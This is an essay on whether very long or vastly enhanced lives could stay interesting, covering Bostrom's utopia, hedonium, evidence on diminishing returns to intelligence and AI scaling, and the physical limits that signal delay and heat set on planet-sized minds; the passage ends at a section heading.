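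Bostrom's utopians might spend their time appreciating art, with minds enhanced to see far more in it than any living critic can. Over a billion years they could finish all the art that humans have made, though AI systems could make new art faster than anyone could take it in. Bostrom isn't sure whether they would eventually exhaust all possible art too. If they did, he suggests, they could slightly adjust their standards for what is interesting and learn to appreciate finer distinctions.

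Changing your standards in this way sounds like cheating, and sometimes it would be. A wine expert who learns to tell two neighbouring vineyards apart has discovered an existing difference, and could show a sceptical friend how to taste it. Peer could presumably describe tiny differences in grain between his table legs, but few people would conclude that his life was interesting. As a rough test, a change of standards is fairly innocent if your earlier self would agree, once shown the new distinctions, that they were worth noticing. But a million small changes might each pass this test and together still leave someone as absorbed in table legs as Peer is, just as, on Schechtman's view, a person can lose their identity slowly.

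Bostrom also questions whether a good life has to be interesting all the time. Decades of study might permanently use up what Shakespeare has to offer one person, but a cup of tea is "quite renewable". The 162,330th cup, on your 200th birthday, might be as good as one you had a century earlier. That is a little over two cups a day, and few people would say that drinking that much tea wastes a life. But tea is usually only part of a life, while carving table legs took up nearly all of Peer's.

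Bostrom points out that life already becomes less interesting in one sense as people age. A toy xylophone can change a one-year-old's picture of the world by a larger percentage than any lecture could change an adult's. But adults can think far more sophisticated thoughts, and he suggests that people who miss childhood may miss being looked after, or the time before they had to pay bills or watch their parents die, rather than their old rate of learning. If so, percentage growth may matter less to a good life than Yudkowsky assumes in his calculations about endless improvement.

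The life of a mind that had stopped developing might still be varied. Bostrom compares it to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns from fixed rules within fixed limits. Yudkowsky could object that these patterns differ only in the colours of their pixels. But chess also has fixed rules, and players have found new ideas in it for centuries. Bostrom's comparison is reassuring only if such a life would be more like chess than like a kaleidoscope.

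Bostrom also considers whether vast populations, as well as very long lives, would exhaust what is interesting. The answer depends on whether a life has to interest an outside observer or the person living it. Suppose there are a billion importantly different kinds of life, and a trillion trillion people to live them. On average, a quadrillion people would live each kind. A historian looking from outside would soon lose interest. But each person could still fall in love for the first time, and wouldn't enjoy it less because others had done the same. A large population is more likely to spoil discovery. A reader of Complex Novelty feared that once people could copy insights directly from one brain to another, working one out for yourself would feel like pretending, so only insights new to everyone would be fun. This is probably too gloomy, since people still do crosswords that others have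 solved. But someone who wants to be the first to discover something could well be disappointed.

Reviewers found the book's answers incomplete. Peter McCluskey's *Book review* says that its many pages on the subject convinced him only that he was confused about which kind of interestingness he values. Alexander wanted stories set in utopia, but wasn't sure he could write one whose characters outsiders would recognise as living happy and meaningful lives. He also doubts that sport would stay exciting. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift in two years, there would be little point in watching you try. He was more impressed by Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where the technology doesn't work and climbers can die. Alexander extends the idea to people who make life interesting again by giving up some of the abilities that had made it too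 easy. They might erase some of their own knowledge, or live for a century as Napoleon with little or no memory of utopia.

### Hedonium and the value of repetition

Hedonists believe that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, so they would say that effort to keep life interesting is worthwhile only if it makes someone feel better. On this view, novelty is good because it usually prevents boredom, which is bad because it is unpleasant. If engineers removed boredom directly, people would no longer need novelty to prevent it.

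For a hedonist, the tenth slice of cake is worth less than the first only because it gives less pleasure. If it gave as much, it would be just as good. A thousand identical hours of bliss worth 10 units each are therefore worth 10,000 units, more than the 9,000 from a thousand different hours worth 9 each. Sternberg, the host of a podcast on the philosophy of death, finds a similar idea in Fischer's work, that repetition can't exhaust the value of anything good in itself. Sternberg adds that an immortal life would still lack many goods that mortals enjoy. On the hedonist view, hedonium, the hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, is no worse for being the same everywhere. One of Yudkowsky's readers saw no reason not to turn into something like it, once nobody else needed help. Another was more horrified by the thought of proving useless theorems for ever, like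 Sisyphus.

Suppose one universe contains a trillion identical minds, each repeating the same perfect hour, and another contains a trillion different minds that are just as happy but compose music, explore and fall in love. Hedonists have to say that the two universes are equally good, and that the first would be better if its minds were even slightly happier. To almost everyone else, the first universe seems to lack something important.

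Hedonists can ask who is worse off because of the sameness. None of the identical minds wants to compose music or is tired of its perfect hour. Only an outsider who compared them would notice the sameness and find it dull, and there are no outsiders. The scenario may also seem bad to us because we imagine ourselves as one of the minds, still able to get bored.

Hedonists can also point to copies of suffering. If someone ran a trillion identical copies of a terrified mind, hardly anyone would say that the second barely mattered because the first felt the same terror. People who count every copy of a pain in full need some reason to discount copies of a joy. A few might answer that identical minds share a single experience. But if each mind saw a slightly different shade of blue, the minds would no longer be identical, and almost nobody who disliked the sameness would be satisfied.

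The comparison with suffering is a good reason not to discount repeated bliss. It works less well against someone who counts every copy in full but thinks that variety is also good. That person can agree that a universe of hedonium would be wonderful and still think that it lacks something, but they have to say how much pleasure they would give up for variety. If hedonium produced ten times as much pleasure as a more interesting universe with the same resources, the interesting universe would be better only if its variety were worth more than nine times its pleasure. Matthew Hammerton, reviewing Bostrom's book, complains of a similar gap. Bostrom suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning but never explains how to weigh one against the other.

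## Whether added intelligence brings ever smaller gains

A mind that wants to keep discovering things, rather than repeat its favourite experiences, needs to become more intelligent. Its prospects depend partly on how much each addition to its intelligence lets it do. The evidence comes from animal brains, AI systems and the mathematics of the problems minds try to solve. All of it is about performance, but the input measured varies.

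### The cost of bigger brains

A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, but cows don't seem any cleverer. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), the science writer Douglas Fox attributes this partly to body size, since a bigger body has more muscles to control and more skin to monitor, and mostly attributes the rest to the brain's wiring.

Among most mammals, species with bigger brains also have bigger neurons, which can connect to more of their neighbours. Bigger neurons sit further apart, so their axons (the fibres that carry their signals) have to be longer. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster. On those figures, an axon that became twice as long would need to be about four times as thick to deliver its signals in the same time, and would use roughly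 eight times as much energy.

Brains need less wiring because they are divided into specialised areas with few long connections between them. The neuroscientist Mark Changizi thinks this specialisation, which people used to see as a mark of intelligence, is largely a way of coping with size. The drawback is that long connections seem to matter a great deal. Studies in 2009 found that people with more direct routes between brain areas tended to have higher IQs or better working memories.

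Smaller neurons would need less wiring but be less reliable. A neuron sends a signal by opening tiny valves called ion channels, and heat sometimes shakes a channel open by accident. This can set off a false signal in a very thin axon, though a thick one has so many channels that a single accidental opening makes no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated how thin an axon can be before false signals make it too unreliable to use. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

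For reasons like these, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian thinks it "very likely that there is a law of diminishing returns" to adding brain cells. Laughlin expects the same, and doubts there is a hard limit.

This is good evidence about what an animal needs to support more neurons, but much weaker evidence about what it could do with another hundred billion of them. Those needs also depend on how the brain is built. When one rodent species has twice the brain mass of another, it has only about 60% more neurons, whereas a primate with twice the brain mass has about twice as many. A brain built like a rodent's with as many neurons as a human's would weigh 45 kilograms instead of 1.4. A biologist who had studied only rodents might have concluded that nothing as intelligent as a human could evolve.

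Engineers can change a mind's design far more than evolution can. Evolution has to modify existing parts, and the human brain already uses 20% of a resting body's energy. A data centre doesn't have to share its energy with a body, and its signals travel much faster than nerve impulses (although delay becomes a problem again in planet-sized systems). Engineers still face the same trade-off between size, energy and noise, because very small transistors also behave unreliably. But they face it at a different point, so we can infer little about the limits of minds in general from the limits of neurons.

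### What a scaling curve measures

AI researchers can study the returns to computing power more directly, by training the same kind of system at many different sizes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues did this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured language models' error in predicting the next piece of a text and found that it followed a power law, proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training.

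With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of only 11%. Halving the error takes 2^20 (about a million) times the computing power, and cutting it to a quarter takes about a trillion times as much.

These returns diminish steeply, but prediction error is a poor measure of a model's usefulness. It averages over every word, and most words are easy to predict. The few difficult ones may include the answer to a long calculation, so a model could become much more useful while its average error barely changed. The error also can't reach zero, because no reader could predict every word of a novel they had never seen.

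*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) considers a task with n steps, where a model gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the result. The model's chance of finishing is p^n, so the longest task it can finish at least half the time has n = ln(1/2) / ln(p) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps in a task finished half the time | Steps gained |
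|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | |
| 99% | 69 | 62 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 624 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 6,238 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long, even though its score on a test of single steps barely changes. To check whether this happens in practice, Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect at one step. Models also made more mistakes when their input contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect missing from the formula. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided this problem.

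The argument shows that a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot, but it doesn't show that the gain takes little computing power. When accuracy is close to 100%, the achievable task length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If the error rate per step fell as slowly as the prediction error that Kaplan and colleagues measured, doubling the task length would take a million times the computing power.

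### Time horizons

In practice, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has grown much faster than that. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the non-profit evaluator METR, proposed a measure called the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months.

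By January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023, or growing about sevenfold a year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

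The 2020 curve can't explain the growth, because nobody has multiplied the computing power behind these models by a million every 131 days. Better training methods, longer reasoning before answering and better error detection presumably all help.

But METR plots horizons against the date, not against computing power or intelligence, and spending on AI has risen enormously over the same period. If a company's sales double every year while its advertising spending quadruples, its returns to advertising are shrinking even though its sales are growing exponentially. Exponential progress over time therefore doesn't rule out diminishing returns to a particular input.

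Each doubling also may not be an equally large improvement. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the later progress more impressive.

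The trend seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A deeper objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If Lewis is right, there is no general answer to whether the returns to intelligence are diminishing, and people have to ask about a particular output they care about, such as diseases cured or theorems proved.

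### Work that is harder to check

The pace of progress also depends on the kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered areas from competition mathematics to self-driving cars and found none where progress was clearly slower than exponential, though the rates differed widely. Time horizons in self-driving doubled only about every 20 months. More recently, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts.

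Judgement is harder to train in this way. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But their judgement is improving too. In a year, the best results on the design tasks went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

Figures from inside AI companies show rapid progress, but also a large gap between the tasks agents sometimes complete and those they complete reliably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam prefers to measure the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, which he puts at about 16 minutes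 at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

These numbers don't fit the simple formula for long tasks. If agents failed only because small errors piled up at a constant rate, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply 80% success on tasks of about 50 minutes. Naam's estimate for OpenAI is less than a third of that, even after he allows for some unclear or impossible requests. Many short tasks must therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with their length, perhaps because they need knowledge the agent doesn't have. Raising the accuracy of each step wouldn't fix those failures.

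METR has also tried to measure how much the same system achieves with more spending. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each further 1%. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, while two older models achieved no real speedup. The AI models were better value than people only on budgets of $3,300 at most.

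Newer models have since replaced all six, so these amounts are out of date, but the pattern still helps separate two inputs that people often confuse. Spending more on one model soon brought smaller gains, while switching to a better model improved results at every level of spending. If larger minds behave similarly, a mind that could gain little more by thinking for longer might still gain a lot by becoming more capable.

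### Whether intelligence can improve itself

Better minds might also be better at improving minds, which would offset diminishing returns. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) doubts that this would lead to runaway growth. He expects AI to surpass humans eventually, but argues that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, for example, but this hadn't improved deep learning itself, so people had to make those improvements.

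Walsh also argues that a system could improve itself forever without becoming much more intelligent. If each generation's improvement is half as large as the last, the system never exceeds twice its original intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, counters that shrinking improvements can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on.

Yampolskiy is right, but his example gives less reason for optimism than it seems to. A system that followed it would need 12,367 generations to reach ten times its original intelligence and about 272 million to reach twenty times. At one generation a day, reaching ten times would take 34 years and reaching twenty times would take about 746,000. His better reply is that the improvements needn't shrink, since a more intelligent system might make more important discoveries about how to improve itself.

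Walsh and Yampolskiy also disagree about speed. Walsh, adapting an idea from the novelist Vernor Vinge, says that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has given a dog thousands of years of training, and that a 1980s processor too slow to recognise live speech could do it if it ran faster. The processor is a poor comparison because someone has already written the speech software. Speed helps a mind that already has a method that would eventually work, and a dog may have no such method for chess.

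Some evidence about self-improvement now comes from METR, which spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises its report. By one index, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated that AI use in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concludes that METR had seen no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

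This counts against Walsh's claim that skill at tasks doesn't carry over to improving AI. It isn't decisive, because METR stressed how uncertain the figures were and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence before publication. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. A loop that speeds up research for a year or two could also slow down long before it produced a planet-sized mind.

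### Processes with no short cut

Some limits come from the problems themselves, so greater intelligence can't remove them. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram calls one of these computational irreducibility. You can work out where a clock's minute hand will be in a million hours without watching it, because its motion repeats. With an irreducible process, the only general way to find out what happens after a million steps is to carry out all of them.

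Wolfram's best-known examples are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its neighbours. Some very simple rules produce patterns that look completely irregular. A more intelligent mind's only advantage in predicting an irreducible pattern would be that it might run the steps faster, and ten times the speed would let it look ten times as far ahead.

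Computer scientists have proved, in the time hierarchy theorem, that some problems can be solved in a given time but not in much less, however cleverly the program is written. It is often hard to prove that a particular process has no such short cut.

Wolfram thinks minds can cope with the world because every irreducible process also contains "pockets of reducibility", meaning regularities that allow shortcuts, such as the laws of planetary motion. He argues that there are infinitely many of these pockets and that science consists of finding more of them. His *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) considers what a brain with 100 trillion neurons could do, compared with the 100 billion or so in ours.

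He expects it to hold more of these regularities in mind at once. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, while a larger brain might use millions, so that one word could replace a whole phrase. Its working memory would exceed the five to seven items adults can manage, so it could follow more deeply nested sentences. It could control machines with more moving parts. People learned to fly helicopters, but nobody could fly a quadcopter until computers handled most of the control. It might also find analogies between fields that no human has time to master together.

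Some of these gains sound modest. Wolfram says that once he understands a more abstract idea, it usually doesn't feel different in structure from the ideas he already had, and he can reason about it in the same ways. There are exceptions, such as his discovery that simple rules can produce very complicated behaviour, which changed how he thought about everything else. If such discoveries become rarer at higher levels, bigger brains will mostly find ideas similar in structure to those they already have.

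However, his experience is weak evidence for that, because he has only understood abstractions that fit into a human brain. A child who had learned to count to 1,000 might likewise report that the higher numbers felt much like the lower ones, while knowing nothing about algebra.

### How chaos limits prediction

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and starts at about a thousandth of the size that would make the forecast useless. The forecast becomes useless after ten doublings, or 20 days. If meteorologists could measure the atmosphere a million times more precisely, the error would need another 20 doublings, so the forecast would last 60 days instead of 20.

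In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features of the atmosphere, such as individual clouds, double much faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in measurement would therefore extend forecasts by less than the one before, and he estimated that even the largest weather patterns would be unpredictable beyond about 17 days. His figure is uncertain, but his reasoning shows how a real problem can have a limit as well as diminishing returns.

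People can sometimes manage a chaotic system without predicting it. An engineer who can't predict the eddies in a river can still build a dam. A far more powerful mind might control some things it couldn't forecast, or arrange its affairs so that they didn't depend on the weather.

### Two ceilings proved in 2026

Mathematicians can sometimes prove the exact limit of possible improvement. One example is matrix multiplication, which combines two square tables of numbers into a third and accounts for much of the work computers do in graphics, science and AI. The method students learn takes about n^3 arithmetic operations for tables with n rows and n columns. Decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually.

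OpenAI has now released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (November 2026). For tables with a million rows, and ignoring constant factors, earlier improvements had cut the number of steps by a factor of about 6,000 compared with the schoolroom method, and the latest cut it by another factor of about five. Even a superintelligence could not lower the exponent further. It could only reduce the constant factors, which can matter a great deal in practice, or build faster computers.

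The other example concerns approximate answers to the problem of dividing the members of a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division can take impossibly long for a large network, but since the 1990s computer scientists have had a fast method that always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. In the 2000s they showed that guaranteeing even slightly more would be NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture was true. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.) In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson discussed the AI-generated proof of that conjecture, which OpenAI had just released.

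The 87.8% limit holds only if P ≠ NP, meaning that a computer can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P = NP, a fast method for finding the best division exists. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture doesn't establish it. The limit also applies only to methods that must work for every network. A clever mind could do better on most of the networks it met, as Walsh accepts, since AI often solves in practice problems that are intractable in the worst case.

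Without a short cut, more computing power helps little with problems like these. If the time to solve a puzzle doubles with each extra piece, a million times the computing power lets a mind handle only about 20 more pieces. But Yampolskiy is right that a mind doesn't need to solve every problem to be far more capable than we are. Plenty of problems at every level of difficulty are solvable, and we can't infer from two proved limits how high the others are.

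### When something other than intelligence is scarce

Even a solvable problem may have to wait for something intelligence can't supply. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei compares this to an air force that has more pilots than planes. He proposes studying the marginal returns to intelligence, as economists study the marginal returns to labour, by asking what else a task needs. The limits he lists include the speed of the physical world, the need for data, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, and laws and customs.

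Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six on trials. A mind that thinks twice as fast finishes in eight years, and one that thinks a million times as fast finishes in just over six. A mind only 20 times as fast already saves 3.8 of the four years spent thinking. Only a mind that found a way to shorten the trials could save much more time.

Amodei expects powerful AI to find many such ways, for instance by designing better experiments, so he thinks the returns will be higher in the long run than at first. Even so, he predicts that systems he imagines as a country of geniuses could speed up biology only tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, though that would still be a huge benefit.

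### From performance to the value of a life

These findings matter most for a mind that values discovery and achievement. If it enjoys problems that are neither trivial nor impossible for it, as Yudkowsky supposes, evidence about performance helps identify those problems. But this evidence doesn't show how many of them are worth solving or how much each one adds to the mind's life.

Suppose a mind's performance rises with the square root of its resources. A hundred times the resources then gives only ten times the performance. If the number of worthwhile projects open to the mind rises with the cube of its performance, it has 1,000 times as many. If the value of its life is proportional to that number, value grows faster than resources despite diminishing returns in performance. If value rises only with the base-ten logarithm of the number of projects, each hundredfold increase in resources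 adds the same 3 units. We could use measurements of AI systems to correct the square root, but not to decide whether to use the cube or the logarithm.

A limit on performance can even be good for the mind that reaches it, since someone who could foresee every move of a game would have little reason to play. Wolfram expects computational irreducibility to guarantee that minds of any size will always have new knowledge to find and will keep encountering surprises. He admits that we might not care about much of this knowledge, a doubt that applies to every argument for endless novelty.

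Perfect performance can spoil an activity. In 2007 researchers used computers to prove that draughts ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. People still enjoy the game because they can't remember the perfect replies to billions of billions of positions. A mind that could remember them would never lose, and would probably find draughts as dull as most adults find noughts and crosses.

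## How signal delay and heat limit the size of a mind

A mind that would benefit from growing still has to obey physics. As it gets bigger, signals take longer to cross it and heat has further to travel to get out. Futurists often discuss both problems using the example of a Jupiter brain, a hypothetical computer or mind the size of a planet. Anders Sandberg worked through them in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) and returned to them in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*

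### How far a signal gets in one cycle

Computers work in short steps called cycles. Suppose every part of a spherical mind of radius R must receive a signal from every other part once per cycle. No signal can travel faster than light, whose speed c is about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a signal crossing the full diameter, 2R, takes at least 2R/c seconds. If a cycle lasts t seconds, 2R/c must be less than t, so R must be less than tc/2. If a part must send a signal and receive a reply within one cycle, the limit falls to tc/4.

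A cycle of one nanosecond (a billionth of a second), roughly that of an ordinary processor, limits the radius to 15 centimetres. A cycle a million times shorter limits it to 0.15 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The table shows how long light takes to cross much larger systems.

| System | Diameter | Crossing time in seconds | Crossing time in nanosecond cycles | Fastest rate at which the whole can stay in step |
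|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 cm | 3.3 × 10^-11 | 0.03 | 30 billion cycles a second |
| Planet | 12,000 km | 0.04 | 40 million | 25 cycles a second |
| Jupiter | 140,000 km | 0.47 | 470 million | 2 cycles a second |
| Shell the size of Earth's orbit | 300 million km | 1,000 | 1 trillion | 1 cycle every 17 minutes |
| Galaxy | 100,000 light-years | 3.2 × 10^12 | 3.2 × 10^21 | 1 cycle every 100,000 years |

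If a nanosecond cycle felt as long as a second, a message would take about 15 months to cross the planet, 15 years to cross Jupiter and 32,000 years to cross the shell.

The important quantity is the ratio of signal delay to cycle time. When it is well below one, every part can use the latest results from all the others, but when it is far above one, the parts must wait or work with old information. Sandberg's post puts the ratio between 0.1 and 10 for the human brain, where delays run from a few milliseconds to about 100. For a chip, it estimates about 0.3, assuming signals travel at a tenth of the speed of light. A ratio near one makes sense for a system that has to work as a unit, because a much higher one would keep the parts waiting most of the time, and a much lower one would mean the designer could have added more parts or made them faster.

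Jeffrey Shainline, a physicist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, derived a similar limit from brain rhythms in *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (2018). He proposes that a group of neurons can act together only if a signal can cross it within one period of their shared rhythm. If signals travel at speed v and the rhythm repeats f times a second, the group can be at most v/f across. He checked this against the human cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Signals in the cortex travel at about 2 metres per second, and rhythms of about 6 cycles per second seem to coordinate it, so the formula gives a limit of about 33 centimetres. Spread flat, the cortex would cover a square with sides of about 31 centimetres.

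The match is a little lucky, because the rhythms he has in mind range from 4 to 8 cycles per second, which would give 25 to 50 centimetres. Sandberg's 1999 paper also gets a ratio near one for the brain, but with signals 50 times as fast and a cycle of only a millisecond. The ratio depends on which process in the brain you count as a cycle.

Better technology will tend to make the ratio worse. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Sandberg notes that signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70% of the speed of light, so they can't get much faster. But he estimates that processors could become about 100,000 times faster before reaching the limits of ordinary matter. As processors speed up, the region that can stay synchronized shrinks.

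### Large minds at slow speeds

The parts of a planet-sized mind can stay synchronised at no more than about 25 cycles a second. This is far slower than a computer chip, but faster than the 4 to 8 cycles a second at which Shainline thinks the human cortex coordinates itself. Sandberg calculates that a mind working at human speed could be about 30,000 kilometres across before delays began to slow it down. *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (2025) gives a similar limit of 10,000 to 100,000 kilometres for a unified field of consciousness, though a system that size would not necessarily have a single experience.

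Signaling with light would also let an artificial mind grow much larger than a biological one. The light-based synapses that Shainline proposes would be about 1,000 times as wide as the brain's, but their signals would travel 150 million times as fast. A flat network of them running at the same rhythm as the brain could therefore contain about ten billion times as many synapses. Even if cooling and wiring cut this to 100,000 times as many, signal delay would still leave plenty of room for growth.

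Slowing down helps a mind grow because the volume that signals can reach in one cycle increases with the cube of the cycle time. If each cycle lasts ten times as long, 1,000 times as many parts can stay synchronized. Each part does a tenth as much per second, so together they do 100 times as much.

A mind with competitors might not be able to wait for signals from its distant parts. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) points out that an agent that must respond within a fixed time can use only the computing power that a signal can reach in that time, and that a group of communicating agents faces the same limit. For example, a planet-sized mind would be no better than a small one at anything it had to do within a microsecond.

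In an article for Nautilus, the astronomer Gregory Laughlin counts how many times a signal could cross a mind during its life. A signal crosses a human brain in about a millisecond, which allows about two trillion crossings in a lifetime. A mind the size of Earth's orbit would need 63 million years for the same number of crossings. A mind as big as the galaxy would have had time for only about 130,000 since the galaxy formed (Laughlin says 10,000, which is too low for a galaxy 100,000 light-years across). He concludes that living things larger than a star and as complex as a brain wouldn't yet have had time to do anything.

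This is a good reason to doubt that such minds have already evolved. It is a weaker argument against building one, because engineers wouldn't have to wait for evolution and the future may be far longer than the past. Most thoughts also don't need to cross the whole mind.

### The heat limit

A large solid mind may overheat long before signal delay becomes a problem. Suppose each cubic metre of it produces P watts of heat, and it cools only by radiating from its surface into cold space. The total heat produced is the volume times P, or (4/3)πR³P. A surface at an absolute temperature T radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10^-8, so the whole sphere can lose 4πR²σT⁴. Setting the two equal and solving for R gives the largest possible radius:

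R = 3σT⁴/P

The heat a mind produces grows with the cube of its radius, but its surface area grows only with the square. The formula assumes that heat spreads easily from the centre to the surface, so the real limit is stricter.

The human brain produces about 14,300 watts of heat per cubic metre. In his post, Sandberg assumes that molecular matter melts above about 3,600 kelvin (degrees Celsius above absolute zero). At that temperature, a sphere producing heat at the brain's rate could have a radius of at most 2 kilometres. At 100 million watts per cubic metre, roughly the level he assumes for a processor, the limit would be 29 centimetres.

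Few machines would work close to their melting point. In 1999 Sandberg suggested a limit of 600 to 1,000 K for a mind with delicate parts. The radius depends on the fourth power of the temperature, so this limit affects it greatly.

| Surface temperature | Largest radius at the brain's power density |
|---|---|
| 300 K (a warm room) | 10 cm |
| 600 K | 1.5 m |
| 1,000 K | 12 m |
| 3,600 K | 2 km |

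For a planet-sized mind with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, the formula allows less than 5 watts per cubic metre at 3,600 K, about 3,000 times less than the brain produces. At 1,000 K it allows 0.03 watts, about 500,000 times less. (The Sun averages about 0.3 watts per cubic metre, and is hot because it is so large.) So although signal delay would allow a planet-sized mind to think at human speed, heat would prevent it unless the mind's parts used far less power than neurons do.

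### Slow and reversible computing

Erasing information must release some heat. When a computer resets a bit to zero, two possible earlier states become one, so the disorder the bit loses must pass to its surroundings as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) says that today's best logic gates typically release about 100,000 times as much.

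A computer that never erased anything could avoid even this minimum. For example, replacing 3 and 5 with their sum, 8, loses information, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. If the computer also keeps the 3, it can work backwards to the 5, so it has erased nothing. Sandberg cites a proof that a computer can do any calculation reversibly in this way with only modest extra time and memory.

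Reversible computers release less heat per step when they run more slowly. Sandberg's post discusses a design based on quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons. At full speed, it would produce about 62,000 watts per cubic metre, limiting a sphere at 3,600 K to a radius of about 470 metres. At 3% of full speed, it would produce a thousandth as much heat per cubic metre, so the radius could be 470 kilometres.

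The slower sphere would have a billion times the volume of the faster one, so even with every part running at 3% of the speed, it would do about 30 million times as many computations per second. But it would be less unified. Its cycles would last about 32 times as long, so the regions that could stay in step would be 32 times as wide. The whole sphere would be 1,000 times as wide, so it would contain about 30,000 times as many of these regions.

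Reversible computing can't eliminate heat completely, because erasing information releases heat and some erasure is unavoidable. Correcting an error turns any of several wrong states into the one right state, which erases the record of what went wrong. A mind that observes the outside world also keeps taking in information that it can't always remove reversibly, so it must eventually erase some or run out of memory.

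Sandberg's 1999 paper describes a design called Zeus that shows how strict these limits are. Zeus is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, kept at 4 K. Its connections fill nearly all of the interior, and its processing units, each 0.3 millimetres across, form an outer layer about 1,350 metres thick. At that temperature, the ball can lose only about ten billion watts of heat, which limits it to erasing 2.6 × 10^32 bits per second.

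A layer that thick has room for about 5 × 10^28 units. (Sandberg gives a billion times as many, more than would fit in the entire ball.) Each unit could therefore erase only about 5,000 bits per second, although its switches would operate a trillion times per second, so nearly all of Zeus's operations would have to be reversible. Zeus couldn't be much larger, because a solid diamond ball with a radius above about 9,760 kilometres would start to collapse under its own weight.

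### Room for cooling

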